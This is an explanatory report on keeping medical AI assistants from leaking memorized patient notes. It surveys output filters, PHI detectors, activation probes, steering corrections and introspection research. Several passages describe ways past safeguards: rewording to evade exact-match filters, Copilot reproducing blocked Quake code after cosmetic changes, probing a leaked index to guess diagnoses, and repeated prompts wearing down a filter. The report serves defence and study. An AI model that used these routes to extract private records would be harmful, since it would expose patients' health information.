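The index is a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits. To store a sequence, software runs it through several formulas that each give a position in the table, then switches on the bits at those positions. To check a sequence, it runs the same formulas and looks at the bits at those positions. If any of them is off, the sequence was never stored, so the filter never misses a stored sequence. If they are all on, the sequence was probably stored, but other sequences may have switched on the same bits by chance, so the filter occasionally blocks a new one.

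An index of every ten-token sequence in an 800-gigabyte collection of public text took up 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues cut this to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out sequences that appeared only once, since models mostly memorize repeated text. That shortcut would be risky for clinical notes, where private details often appear only once. A hospital wouldn't need it, because a full index of a billion tokens of notes, with one false match per thousand checks, would take up about 1.8 gigabytes.

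### How memorized text gets past the filter

MemFree prevents all exact copying of the sequences in its index, but Ippolito and colleagues argue that this gives a false sense of privacy. A model can change a word or a punctuation mark and then continue the memorized passage. If MemFree blocked "restarted" in the line about Ms. Keller's missed doses, the model might write "resumed", and the reader would still learn that she takes antiretrovirals.

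Users can also get around a matching filter without meaning to. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. But when the researchers put a comment symbol at the start of each line, or gave the variables French names, it wrote the whole function in the new style. A request to turn a clinical note into a letter changes the style in much the same way.

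It is hard to choose how long a matching sequence must be before the filter blocks it. A filter that blocks ten-token matches would miss a sentence as short as "She has HIV", but one that blocks three-token matches would stop much ordinary medical English. Even the ten-token filter would block many of the template lines in hospital notes. It would also stop the assistant from quoting a note the user had just pasted in, unless the developer exempted text from the prompt.

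Blocking a token can also make an answer wrong. Many of the passages that stayed close to the original under MemFree were lists of numbers, where the filter forced a change only every ten tokens or so. In a list of lab results or drug doses, the next most likely token may be a different number. The filter would then leave most of a patient's results unchanged and replace one with a wrong value.

### Rewording copied passages

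*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a later method for repairing the whole passage instead of one token. It uses a Bloom filter to find copied text in a finished answer, then has a second model reword that text. It checks the new version and repeats the process if long quotes remain. After a set number of attempts, it can withhold the answer.

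The researchers tested BloomScrub on models they had fine-tuned on news articles. Without a filter, about 20% of answers contained a quote longer than 100 characters. Rewording reduced this to 0.1% or less. Between 6% and 11% of answers still contained a quote longer than 50 characters, and withholding those answers brought the figure to zero.

BloomScrub preserved the facts in the articles almost perfectly. On questions about one set of articles, the accuracy score was 47.9% without the filter and 47.8% with it. Preserving facts is acceptable for copyright, which generally doesn't protect them, but a patient's record usually needs protection because of the facts in it. BloomScrub would let through "She is being treated for HIV" if it reworded a line from Ms. Keller's note. It also tends to keep long names that have no natural substitute, such as the full name of a church.

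*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025) introduces TokenSwap, which disrupts copying without an index. It uses a small second model to choose among 110 common grammatical words, such as "the" and "in". Small models memorize much less, but they are good enough at grammar to keep a sentence readable.

Suppose the main model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.1, while the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.3. TokenSwap keeps the main model's total for these words, 0.7, but divides it in the small model's proportions. "The" falls to 0.28 and "a" rises to 0.42, so the model is more likely to write "a" and depart from the memorized text.

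About 23% of the words in ordinary text are on the list, so a long passage gives the small model many chances to change the output. In one test, researchers trained a model on 2,000 passages until it could reproduce 83% of a set of stories word for word. TokenSwap cut that to 0.1%. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model that had memorized text during its normal training, TokenSwap cut exact copies from 65% to 6% of 184 known passages.

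TokenSwap leaves names, numbers and diagnoses to the main model. If that model gives "HIV" a probability of 0.9 after "Ms. Keller has", TokenSwap doesn't change that probability. Prashant and colleagues designed the method to stop models from copying long passages, and they recommend additional safeguards for sensitive data.

### The index is also patient data

A matching filter for clinical notes needs an index of those notes, which the hospital must also protect. A Bloom filter contains no readable text, but anyone who obtains it can test guesses against it. If it stores ten-token sequences, an attacker who knows nine consecutive tokens from a patient's note could check whether "HIV" or "diabetes" comes next, then move forward one token and guess again. Leaving names out of the index would reduce the harm from a leak, but the filter would be less able to catch names.

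The filter can also leak information to people who never see the index. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that blocking training text can reveal what the training data contain.

A hospital that buys a finished model can't build the index without access to the training notes.

### Detecting PHI in the answer

A PHI detector marks names, dates, addresses and other identifiers wherever they appear, using rules, a trained model or both, and doesn't need the assistant's training data. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) compared several detectors on 1,307 nursing notes and 1,051 synthetic clinical queries. The notes contained realistic substitutes for the original identifiers. Burkin's own tool combines rules with a language model that runs on the hospital's computers, and one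 version adds a detector trained on clinical notes.

| Detector | Identifiers found in notes | Correct flags in notes | Identifiers found in queries | Correct flags in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's tool, set to find as much as possible | 98.9% | 54.3% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Burkin's tool, set to avoid false alarms | 96.5% | 83.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 96.1% | 63.6% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
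| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 96.7% |

Privacy Filter missed two-thirds of the identifiers in the nursing notes, although OpenAI describes it as having "frontier personal data detection capability". The comparison favors Burkin's tool, because Burkin had adjusted it after studying its mistakes on other notes from the same collection, while the other detectors ran without such tuning. Because of the large differences between notes and queries, a hospital would also have to test a detector on its own assistant's answers.

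Even a perfect PHI detector would be poor at detecting recall. In Ms. Keller's letter, it would flag her name and the date of her visit, even though the receptionist typed them in and the letter needs them. It would also flag an invented name in a practice case for medical students, because nothing in the name shows whether the patient exists. But it could pass "Keep taking your HIV medication" even if the model had recalled the diagnosis, because the sentence contains no identifier.

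Ignoring details that already appear in the prompt or a connected chart would remove many of these false alarms. The developer could also add a check for sensitive diagnoses, but paraphrases are hard to catch. "Keep taking the tablets that control the virus" doesn't name HIV, though Ms. Keller's family might understand what it means. A language model could recognize the hint, but it could also repeat GPT-5's mistake of treating common symptoms as a diagnosis.

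Removing everything a detector flags can damage the medical content. For example, deleting a patient's age may also delete the reason for a lower dose. Aghakasiri and colleagues had physicians review samples of 500 passages that de-identification tools had wrongly removed or changed. In one sample, 14 of the errors affected clinical information, compared with 444 in another, and the physicians rated 387 of those 444 as having a high clinical impact. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a tool for Greek clinical text that altered 2.8% of the clinical details it should have left alone, and treats such errors as a safety problem separate from privacy.

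### Comparing probabilities with a reference model

A reference model offers a way to look for the effect of the records themselves. The filter gives both models the same prompt and the same partial answer, then divides the main model's probability for the next word by the reference model's. A high ratio means that the main model learned something that makes the word much more likely. These invented figures show how the comparison could work:

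| Next word | Main model | Reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HIV", recalled from Ms. Keller's notes | 0.60 | 0.002 | 300 |
| "depression", recalled from another patient's notes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| "Keller", which the receptionist typed in | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
| A drug abbreviation that only this hospital uses | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 |

This method avoids some of a PHI detector's false alarms because both models are given the name in the prompt. It can also catch a recalled fact when the sentence stating it appears nowhere in the notes. But the ratio may barely rise for a recalled diagnosis that is common, and may rise a lot for harmless local knowledge.

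If a hospital compared the main model with the general-purpose model it was built from, the filter would flag much of the medicine that the main model had learned in training. A better reference would be a model trained on similar notes about different patients. The hospital could split its patients into two groups and train one model on each, keeping all of a patient's notes together. Relatives' notes could still put the same fact in both groups, and neither model would then give it a low probability.

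Such overlap greatly increased copying in tests of CP-Fuse, a related method. CP-Fuse blends the probabilities of two models so that neither has too much influence on the answer, rather than flagging anything. When Prashant and colleagues trained the two models on entirely separate stories, the blend copied none of them exactly, but it copied 49% when 500 stories appeared in both training sets. CP-Fuse also needs roughly twice the memory of one model, and a reference filter would need a similar amount. The filter would also need the main model's probabilities, which a hospital using a commercial assistant may not be able to see.

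### Most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers contains recalled patient details, and a filter catches 99% of those answers but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 1 in 10,000 rate is only an illustration, because the extraction studies tested research models with prompts designed to reveal memorized text. Among a million answers, 100 contain recalled details, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only about 1 in 100 flags is correct.

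Catching the last case of recall would hardly change that share. Reducing false alarms would change it a great deal:

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | False alarms per million answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

A developer could also run the filter only on answers about an identifiable person, where recall would do harm. If these made up 5% of answers and included all 100 cases of recall, the same filter would raise about 500 false alarms instead of 9,999, and about one flag in six would be correct.

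The 99% catch rate would also offer less protection against someone deliberately looking for a patient's secrets. If every attempt prompted recall and had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 100 different wordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A second check or a cheaper response

A second check can remove many false alarms because it only has to examine the flagged answers. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. It would leave 94 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so about one in six would be right. It would also reject five real cases of recall that the first check had flagged.

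This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same template lines caused errors in both, and the second check wrongly confirmed half of the first's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

Burkin's experiments with PHI detection show why a different model should do the second check. When the language model reviewed some of the flags from the separately trained detector, the share of flags in the nursing notes that were correct rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of identifiers found fell only from 98.9% to 98.2%. In an earlier test, the same language model reviewed its own findings and threw out about a quarter of the real identifiers, while the share of correct flags rose by only about three percentage points.

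How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how the system responds to an alarm. The first filter alone raises 101 false alarms for each real case, so refusing to answer after every alarm is justified only if preventing one disclosure outweighs the harm of 101 needless refusals. Adding the second check reduces that number to about five. Rewording the answer instead of refusing can have a similar effect. If a needless rewording did a twentieth of the harm of a needless refusal, 101 of them would do about as much harm as five refusals.

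The rewording would protect Ms. Keller only if it removed the private fact, for instance by changing "your HIV medication" to "your medication". It would also have to keep harmless answers accurate almost every time. If the rewriting model introduced a medical error in 1% of the 9,999 false alarms, it would create about 100 errors while preventing at most 99 disclosures.

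## Can the model itself notice that it is recalling?

A filter outside the model can use only the finished text, or at most the probability of each word. There is far more information inside the model, where each layer (one step in a long calculation) produces thousands of numbers called activations at every token. These numbers might differ depending on whether the model is reproducing Ms. Keller's note or drawing a conclusion from her symptoms.

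The claim that recall leaves a trace in the model's activations needs separate evidence from the claim that the model can use this trace, for example to answer correctly when the receptionist asks where "HIV" came from. A researcher could read the trace with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, even if the model couldn't report it.

### A single activation that separates memorized text

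An early result suggested that the trace is easy to read. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for it in Pythia 1B, a small open model, as follows:

1. Collect 100 passages that the model continues with very high confidence, such as famous speeches, Bible verses, licenses and nursery rhymes.
2. Pair each one with an unmemorized passage of similar style and length.
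3. Label 10,000 tokens by hand, half memorized and half not, with no more than 100 from any passage.
4. Rank the model's activations by how well they separate the two groups.

The best activation, in layer 10, sorted the tokens with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't describe a separate test set for this figure, so Slonski apparently measured it on the same tokens used to choose the activation. Those tokens came from only about 200 passages, and neighboring tokens in a speech are far from independent. Accuracy on new text could be lower.

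Slonski then used another activation from the same layer to label two million tokens of general text, and trained probes on those labels. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy, but this mainly shows that they agreed with the activation that supplied the labels.

The same method also produced a probe for repetition, which is text the model copies from earlier in the prompt. When the prompt already contained five exact copies of a memorized speech, the repetition probe scored the next copy at 100 out of 100, and the memorization score fell from 98.6 to 40.8. Together, probes like these might help show whether the model copied a diagnosis from a pasted chart or recalled it, though Slonski did not test that use.

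### Different routes to the same text

Exact copying doesn't always come from memorization. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models completed some passages word for word even though researchers had removed those passages from the training data. A useful probe would therefore have to distinguish text the model recalled from text it guessed by luck or could easily predict.

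Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall*, looked for that difference in attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. They gave Pythia models the first half of 64-token passages from the training data and sorted the results into three groups:

- **Guess:** the model reproduces the second half exactly, but most of it follows from the first half, as in a repeated phrase.
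- **Recall:** the model reproduces the second half exactly, and the first half doesn't explain most of it.
- **Non-memorized:** the model writes something else.

They then trained image classifiers to recognize each group from its pattern of attention weights. The lowest F1 score for any group was 89.0%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. An older system with four groups scored 64.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model relied more on its lower layers for guessed passages and more on its upper layers for recalled ones.

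For clinical notes, this distinction could help a probe ignore a predictable list of symptoms and respond to a patient's own history. But the classifiers used attention weights from complete passages, including the second half, so the study doesn't show that a probe could give a warning before the private detail appears.

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) is more relevant to prevention because it studies how recall begins. The researchers searched GPT-Neo-125M for circuits, small sets of internal connections that are enough to produce a particular behavior. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model continued perfectly and shortened each opening until the model no longer followed the original. This let them compare the model's internal activity just before recall began with its activity once recall was under way.

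A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely accounted for whether the model started recalling. Disrupting it also stopped recall that had already begun, reducing how often the model chose the memorized next token from 97% to 12%. The circuits that kept recall going had much less control over whether it started.

Blocking recall worked on other kinds of text too. On web pages, disrupting the starting circuit cut the share of memorized next tokens from 90.5% to 5.2%. Attempts to trigger recall with the same circuits had much weaker effects. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a safeguard might work better if it targeted the trigger rather than the stored text, which may be spread throughout the model.

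The circuits worked poorly when the researchers disabled connections in other standard ways, so the result depends partly on their specially matched examples. GPT-Neo-125M is about 70 times smaller than the model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on family-practice notes. A larger model may have several triggers, or no trigger this compact.

### Correcting activations when a probe responds

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a probe to change the model's output as it writes. Their method, Gated Subspace Steering, starts with the same comparison as a reference-model filter. For each token in a set of training passages, they calculate:

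ω = log(main model's probability) − log(reference model's probability)

In the previous section's invented example, the main model's probability for "HIV" was 300 times the reference model's, so ω is log(300), or about 5.7. For "Keller", it is about 0.01. The rest of the method works as follows:

1. **Build the probe.** At one layer, find a direction u in the activations that responds strongly to tokens with a high ω, while limiting its response to other tokens. For a token with activations h, the response is s = u · h.
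2. **Build the correction.** Find a second direction, v, along which a change in the activations makes the memorized token less likely.
3. **Set a threshold ε.** A typical setting lets the probe exceed it at about 10% of tokens in a sample of text.
4. **Correct only above the threshold.** If |s| > ε, replace h with h − βsv, where β sets the strength. Otherwise, leave h alone.

Suppose the threshold ε is 2 and β is 0.5. A response of 3 would subtract 1.5v from the activations, and a response of 1 would change nothing. For the larger models, the researchers instead based the correction on how far the response exceeded the threshold.

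The reference model is needed only to build the probe. Once the assistant is in use, the method adds a few multiplications per token, whereas a reference-model filter runs two models for every answer.

The ratio located memorized text well. In tests with planted text, ω identified the tokens whose probability had risen most from training with an AUROC of 0.99. In another test it scored 0.95, while the main model's confidence alone scored 0.48. It depended on a reference model that had seen little of the text. As the reference model's exposure increased, the AUROC for recognizing memorized passages fell from 0.92 to 0.49.

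The probe, which has to work without the reference model, was less accurate. On two small models, it distinguished memorized passages from others with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.93. It also responded at least once in most ordinary passages, as the next table shows.

| Model and rule | Memorized passages with a response | Ordinary passages with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, one token above the threshold | 96.9% | 78.4% |
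| Pythia-2.8B, two tokens in a row | 89.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, one token | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, two in a row | 89.3% | 83.7% |

A developer therefore could not treat every response from the probe as a sign of recall, even before allowing for how rarely recall occurs. The probe can still help the developer decide where to apply a small correction.

### What the correction prevents and damages

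The best results came from tiny models built to test memorization. In one that did arithmetic, the correction cut the share of memorized sequences it reproduced from 34.6% to zero, and accuracy stayed at 97.0%.

The correction worsened the prediction of ordinary text more on larger models. On Pythia-6.9B, it cut the share of known memorized passages that the model reproduced from 89.3% to 7.0%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.5 to 29.2. Applying the correction took 0.2 seconds in the researchers' comparison, while seven other methods took between 36 and 519 seconds. The 0.2 seconds excludes the one-time work of building the probe.

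Zhang and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the problem of patient data. They mixed 100 fictional customer records, each with a name, an email address, a phone number and an account ID, into a set of 1,000 math problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them for six passes. They then asked for each record with the same request they had used in training. The table shows the results with the stronger of two corrections, applied whenever a single token exceeded the threshold.

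| Copies of each record | Full records extracted, before → after | Math problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 59.7% → 34.0% |
| 3 | 77% → 1% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| 8 | 100% → 84% | 60.0% → 47.3% |

With one copy, almost nothing could be extracted even without the correction, yet the correction reduced the model's math accuracy by more than two-fifths. With three copies, it stopped nearly all extraction, but the model solved only about a third as many problems as before. A weaker correction at three copies left accuracy higher, at 55%, but 59% of the records could still be extracted. With eight copies, most records and every email address could still be extracted despite the correction.

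Requiring two tokens in a row above the threshold reduced the model's problem-solving ability less, but it also protected fewer records. At three copies, the model solved 46.7% of the problems and revealed 35% of the records. At eight copies, it revealed all the records.

The researchers also ran a test they call "healthcare", using 150 biomedical research abstracts instead of patient notes. The correction cut exact copying from 91.3% to 2.7%, while perplexity on a set of control documents rose from 1.09 to 20.9. A perplexity of 1.09 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 92%, which is implausibly high for abstracts it had never seen. It may have seen the control documents too, so this test gives little idea of how the correction would affect an answer about a new patient.

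Even a successful correction leaves the memorized text in the model's weights. If a developer switches the correction off, or someone obtains a copy of the model without it, the model can produce that text again. A hospital using a commercial assistant usually can't add a correction itself, because it has no access to the model's activations.

### Asking the model where an answer came from

Training a probe requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can ask a model a question. If the receptionist asked where the HIV diagnosis came from, the assistant would almost certainly answer fluently. The answer would be useful only if it depended on how the model had produced the diagnosis.

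*Context or Knowledge* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can notice when it is recalling. Researchers had four models answer factual questions, then asked them whether each answer came from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. Between the two questions, the researchers altered the model's cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens.

Changing or removing the cached document never changed the source the models reported. Replacing the cached question and answer with identically worded ones from another run made every eligible report match that run. The reports therefore depended on something left over from producing the answer, not on checking the document again.

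A report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. On the two smaller models, the researchers could reverse between 98.9% and 100% of the reports by adjusting the cached values, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. "Own knowledge" is also too broad a category for a medical assistant, because it covers textbook medicine, another patient's record and a diagnosis the model has invented.

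*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's activations with and without a supplied document to detect whether the document was in the training data. This comes closer to the question of recall, but according to the paper, the method can't verify the source of an individual answer.

### Reporting an implanted concept

Other experiments test whether models can report an internal state that researchers have created. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's activations for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt. They added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, which implants the concept of capital letters. When they asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, it sometimes answered yes and named the right concept.

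A model that always answered yes would detect every implanted concept, so detections count only if they are more frequent than false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies this rule and measures detecting a concept separately from naming it. Of 500 concepts, the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 control trials and Llama raised none in 50, but these are too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. The models often detected that something had changed but named the wrong concept. A medical assistant with the same weakness might report that an answer was unusual without being able to say which detail to remove.

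*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can carry an internal trace of something without reporting it. The researchers implanted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened and reported only 0.3% of the implanted concepts. Yet the researchers could read a clear detection signal in its layers, which weakened in the last few layers before the output.

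Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection to 39.9% and increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. The model still named concepts imperfectly. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of the nine possible concepts was correct, while identifying the right one every time would require about 3.2 bits.

These experiments show that some models can report some internal changes. But researchers created those changes and could make them strong, while recall is part of how a model normally predicts text. The researchers didn't implant a memory of a training document, so the experiments don't show whether a model could recognize such a memory.

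### Recognizing a text from training

None of these studies asked a model directly whether a particular text was in its training data, so they don't show whether its answers would be more accurate than chance. Tests that researchers run from outside the model give some idea of how hard it is to tell.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They replaced some of the original text with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs and left the other document out. The original model was an almost perfect reference because it had otherwise seen the same data.

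Without a reference model, the tests had an AUROC of at most about 0.57, within 0.07 of chance. With a close reference model, as few as 13 pairs were enough to detect training on a whole collection with an 80% chance of success. Single documents were still hard to identify.

An assistant that judged only by its own confidence would have the same problem, because it can't consult a version of itself that never saw Ms. Keller's record. Its activations might contain more information than its probabilities, but these tests don't measure that.

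Banaei and colleagues also repeated the later training that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect of having seen a document remained. Chat training may therefore preserve much of this effect even if it makes the model less likely to continue a note word for word.

### From famous speeches to patient notes

None of these studies tested a probe, a circuit or a model's self-report on patient notes, and there are good reasons to expect worse results on them.

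Famous speeches appear many times in web text, but a patient's note rarely appears more than once in a hospital's records, although later notes may repeat parts of it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites earlier research in which detectors of memorized text performed close to chance on passages that appeared only once.

Researchers disagree about whether models memorize rare text. Dentan and colleagues argue that such memorization may be largely an illusion, because many apparent cases have near-copies in the training data or follow a template. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) treats it as real and traces how it develops in Pythia models. After three training passes, the family-practice model did reproduce many private passages that had appeared in only one note, and a probe trained on speeches could miss those passages.

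A probe could also flag text that reveals nothing. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe flagged even though the model predicted them poorly. Most were templates with a few changed details, such as a different name. Another 18% were disclaimers or phrases such as "click here", which Slonski counts as mistakes. In hospital notes, a probe might make the same mistake with template lines such as "Patient denies chest pain".

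The opposite error, failing to detect recall, is more dangerous. When Slonski replaced words in memorized speeches with synonyms and put five other reworded versions before them, the average memorization score fell from 98.6 to 4.2. The added versions caused some of that drop, since putting them before an unchanged speech lowered the score to 47.2. But the model still predicted the reworded speeches better than unfamiliar ones treated the same way, so some memory was apparently still influencing the output when the probe had almost stopped responding.

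Zhang and colleagues' correction has a related weakness. With the correction at a low strength, Pythia-2.8B copied 24.8% of passages exactly, down from 53.5%, but the share that stayed close in meaning without matching exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%.

Even for text that a model reproduces exactly, the choice of measurement can change the conclusion about memorization. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted 20 secret codes in a model's training text, then trained it further on unrelated examples. They use "probe" to mean a measure of the model's output, not a classifier that reads activations. Their main measure averaged how well the model predicted the first 20 tokens of each planted text, which left out the last four of the code's 13 tokens.

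In one case, the average barely moved, although the share of attempts in which the model gave the correct code fell from 100% to 88%, with the damage in the code's last token. In another, the average changed noticeably, but about 99% of the change came from the ordinary words before the code, and the model still produced every code correctly. In a third, a partly trained model seemed to have learned the codes better, judging by the average, but it predicted the full codes less well and produced none of them.

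Fan and colleagues picked these cases from 34 combinations after seeing the results, so the cases don't show how common such disagreements are. Averaging would be a severe problem in a letter that contains one private word. If "HIV" has an ω of 5.7 and the other 99 tokens have an ω of zero, the average for the letter is only 0.06. A probe for a medical assistant would have to examine the diagnosis itself.

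A medical probe would also need different training examples. Slonski's labels separate memorized wording from other wording, but a medical probe would have to separate a recalled diagnosis from the same diagnosis inferred from the prompt. Matching patients in the training data with similar patients outside it could help supply those examples, as long as developers then tested the probe on patients whose notes they had not used to build it.

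## When should the assistant answer, generalize or decline?

An assistant that can't tell whether it is recalling a patient still has to decide what to say. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, can help it decide. Under this theory, sharing a fact is proper if it fits the norms of the setting, rather than if the fact is classed as public. Those norms depend on who tells whom, about whom, what kind of fact it is, and for what purpose.

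Ms. Keller's doctor can tell a pharmacist about her HIV medication so that the pharmacist can fill the prescription. It would be wrong for the doctor to tell her employer, or for the pharmacist to tell a neighbor, even though the fact is the same. The kind of fact matters too. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that revealing a low white blood cell count is far less risky than revealing HIV status.

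Recalling a patient's details breaks these norms almost every time. Ms. Keller told her doctor about her health to get treatment, and the doctor wrote it down for colleagues who would treat her. A model that has memorized the note may repeat it to anyone who types the right prompt. This is a problem even when that person is a new doctor entitled to know, because the new doctor can't check the fact or see how old it is.

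The theory is hard for an assistant to apply because it usually can't verify who is typing or why, and anyone can claim to be Ms. Keller's cardiologist. The norms are also unsettled in places. For example, two practices could reasonably disagree about whether a receptionist who drafts letters should see a patient's HIV status.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, makes protecting privacy a root rule, which neither users nor developers who build on the model can switch off. The model must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. OpenAI adds that what counts as private depends partly on context, and that the model should cite a source for personal data when possible.

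Most of the examples involve contact details. The model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal cell number. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it. A separate rule allows this kind of reworking as long as the model adds nothing sensitive and doesn't fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from a new version of it.

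OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, organizing the October 29, 2026, version around five values, including harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change is that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of root rules.

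The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers how models should use memories, earlier chats and data from connected tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls this the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without revealing private information.

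Anthropic addresses training data more directly in an archived privacy notice. It writes that the principles it uses to train Claude include specific privacy rules, particularly for people who are not public figures. It says these train Claude not to disclose or repeat personal data it may have picked up incidentally in training, "even if prompted".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company currently intends for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, so Claude's treatment of a private person may depend more on judgment. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that it covers a model built for medical work. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't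 always behave as described.

Neither approach fully resolves the case of the receptionist's letter. OpenAI's rule applies to requests for private information, but the receptionist asked only for a letter. Anthropic's aim covers the recalled diagnosis, but the model may not identify it as coming from a patient's record.

### A rule based on the source

A simpler test is whether the assistant can point to a source. Under a source rule, which is a proposal rather than an established standard, an assistant states a fact about a particular patient only if the fact comes from one of these places:

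- the conversation, including files the user has supplied
- a chart that the user is authorized to see
- a publication that the assistant can cite

The table applies the rule to Ms. Keller's letter.

| Draft text | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear Ms. Keller" | The receptionist typed the name | Keep |
| "Thank you for coming in on March 9" | The receptionist typed the date | Keep |
| "Please keep taking your HIV medication" | None | Remove |
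| "Please call us if you have questions about your medicines" | Not needed, since it fits any patient | Keep |

The assistant doesn't need to know whether it recalled the HIV diagnosis or made it up, because the rule removes the sentence either way. The rule would also have kept the invented diabetes out of the London patient's summary and prevented ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his children. Checking whether a detail appears in the prompt is much easier than checking whether it appeared in a billion tokens of training text.

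The rule has to allow medical reasoning, or the assistant would be useless to a doctor. If the conversation describes a cough and weight loss, the assistant can suggest testing for tuberculosis. It should present tuberculosis as a possibility that the symptoms support, not as a fact about the patient.

An assistant can still reveal a memorized detail while appearing to reason from the symptoms. A model that has memorized that a patient has tuberculosis might suggest the disease after reading only about knee pain, then give a plausible medical reason. One safeguard is to ask whether the assistant would say the same about a different patient with the same symptoms. A developer can check this with a perturbation test, but the test may miss recall triggered by details it leaves unchanged.

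### Objections to the source rule

A model might apply the rule badly, for example by claiming that a diagnosis came from the chart when the chart doesn't mention it. Developers can make this harder by requiring the model to attach the relevant line of the chart to every patient fact and having ordinary software confirm that the line exists. A person or a second model would still have to judge whether the line supports the claim. A chart might include the line "Mother had breast cancer," but that doesn't support telling the patient that she has had cancer.

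The conversation can also be an unreliable source. If a user writes, "Maria Keller has HIV, doesn't she?", the assistant can refer to the diagnosis as something the user said, but confirming it would add new information. If the assistant confirmed such guesses, someone could suggest one disease after another until it agreed.

The assistant has to check both where a fact came from and who will read it. Suppose Ms. Keller discussed her HIV treatment with an assistant last month and now wants help asking her employer for a day off. The source rule would allow the assistant to mention HIV because she supplied the fact herself. Under contextual integrity, however, it should write "a medical appointment" instead because her employer will read the request.

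Authorization raises a similar problem. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the right to share what they upload, so a model following that guidance would summarize a stolen record. A stricter assistant could demand proof of permission, but a daughter who pastes in her father's discharge papers rarely has any. The source rule only keeps the assistant from adding private facts that the user lacked, so it doesn't solve this problem.

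"Citable" should also exclude leaked material, such as a hospital file posted online, because citing it would spread the leak. For a private person, the assistant should cite only a publication that the person agreed to, such as an interview or a medical case report. It should also look the publication up, since a citation from memory may be invented.

One practical advantage of the source rule is that the assistant doesn't have to ask users about their motives. It can ask the receptionist to open the chart without asking why she wants the letter. Users can lie about their motives, and honest users may resent being asked. In its rules on illicit requests, OpenAI tells its models never to ask what a user intends in order to decide whether to refuse.

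### Sample notes and teaching cases

The source rule fails when a user asks for a sample discharge note or a teaching case. The user expects a fictional patient, so neither the request nor the answer refers to a particular person. But a model trained on clinical notes could still reproduce a real patient's history with the name missing or changed.

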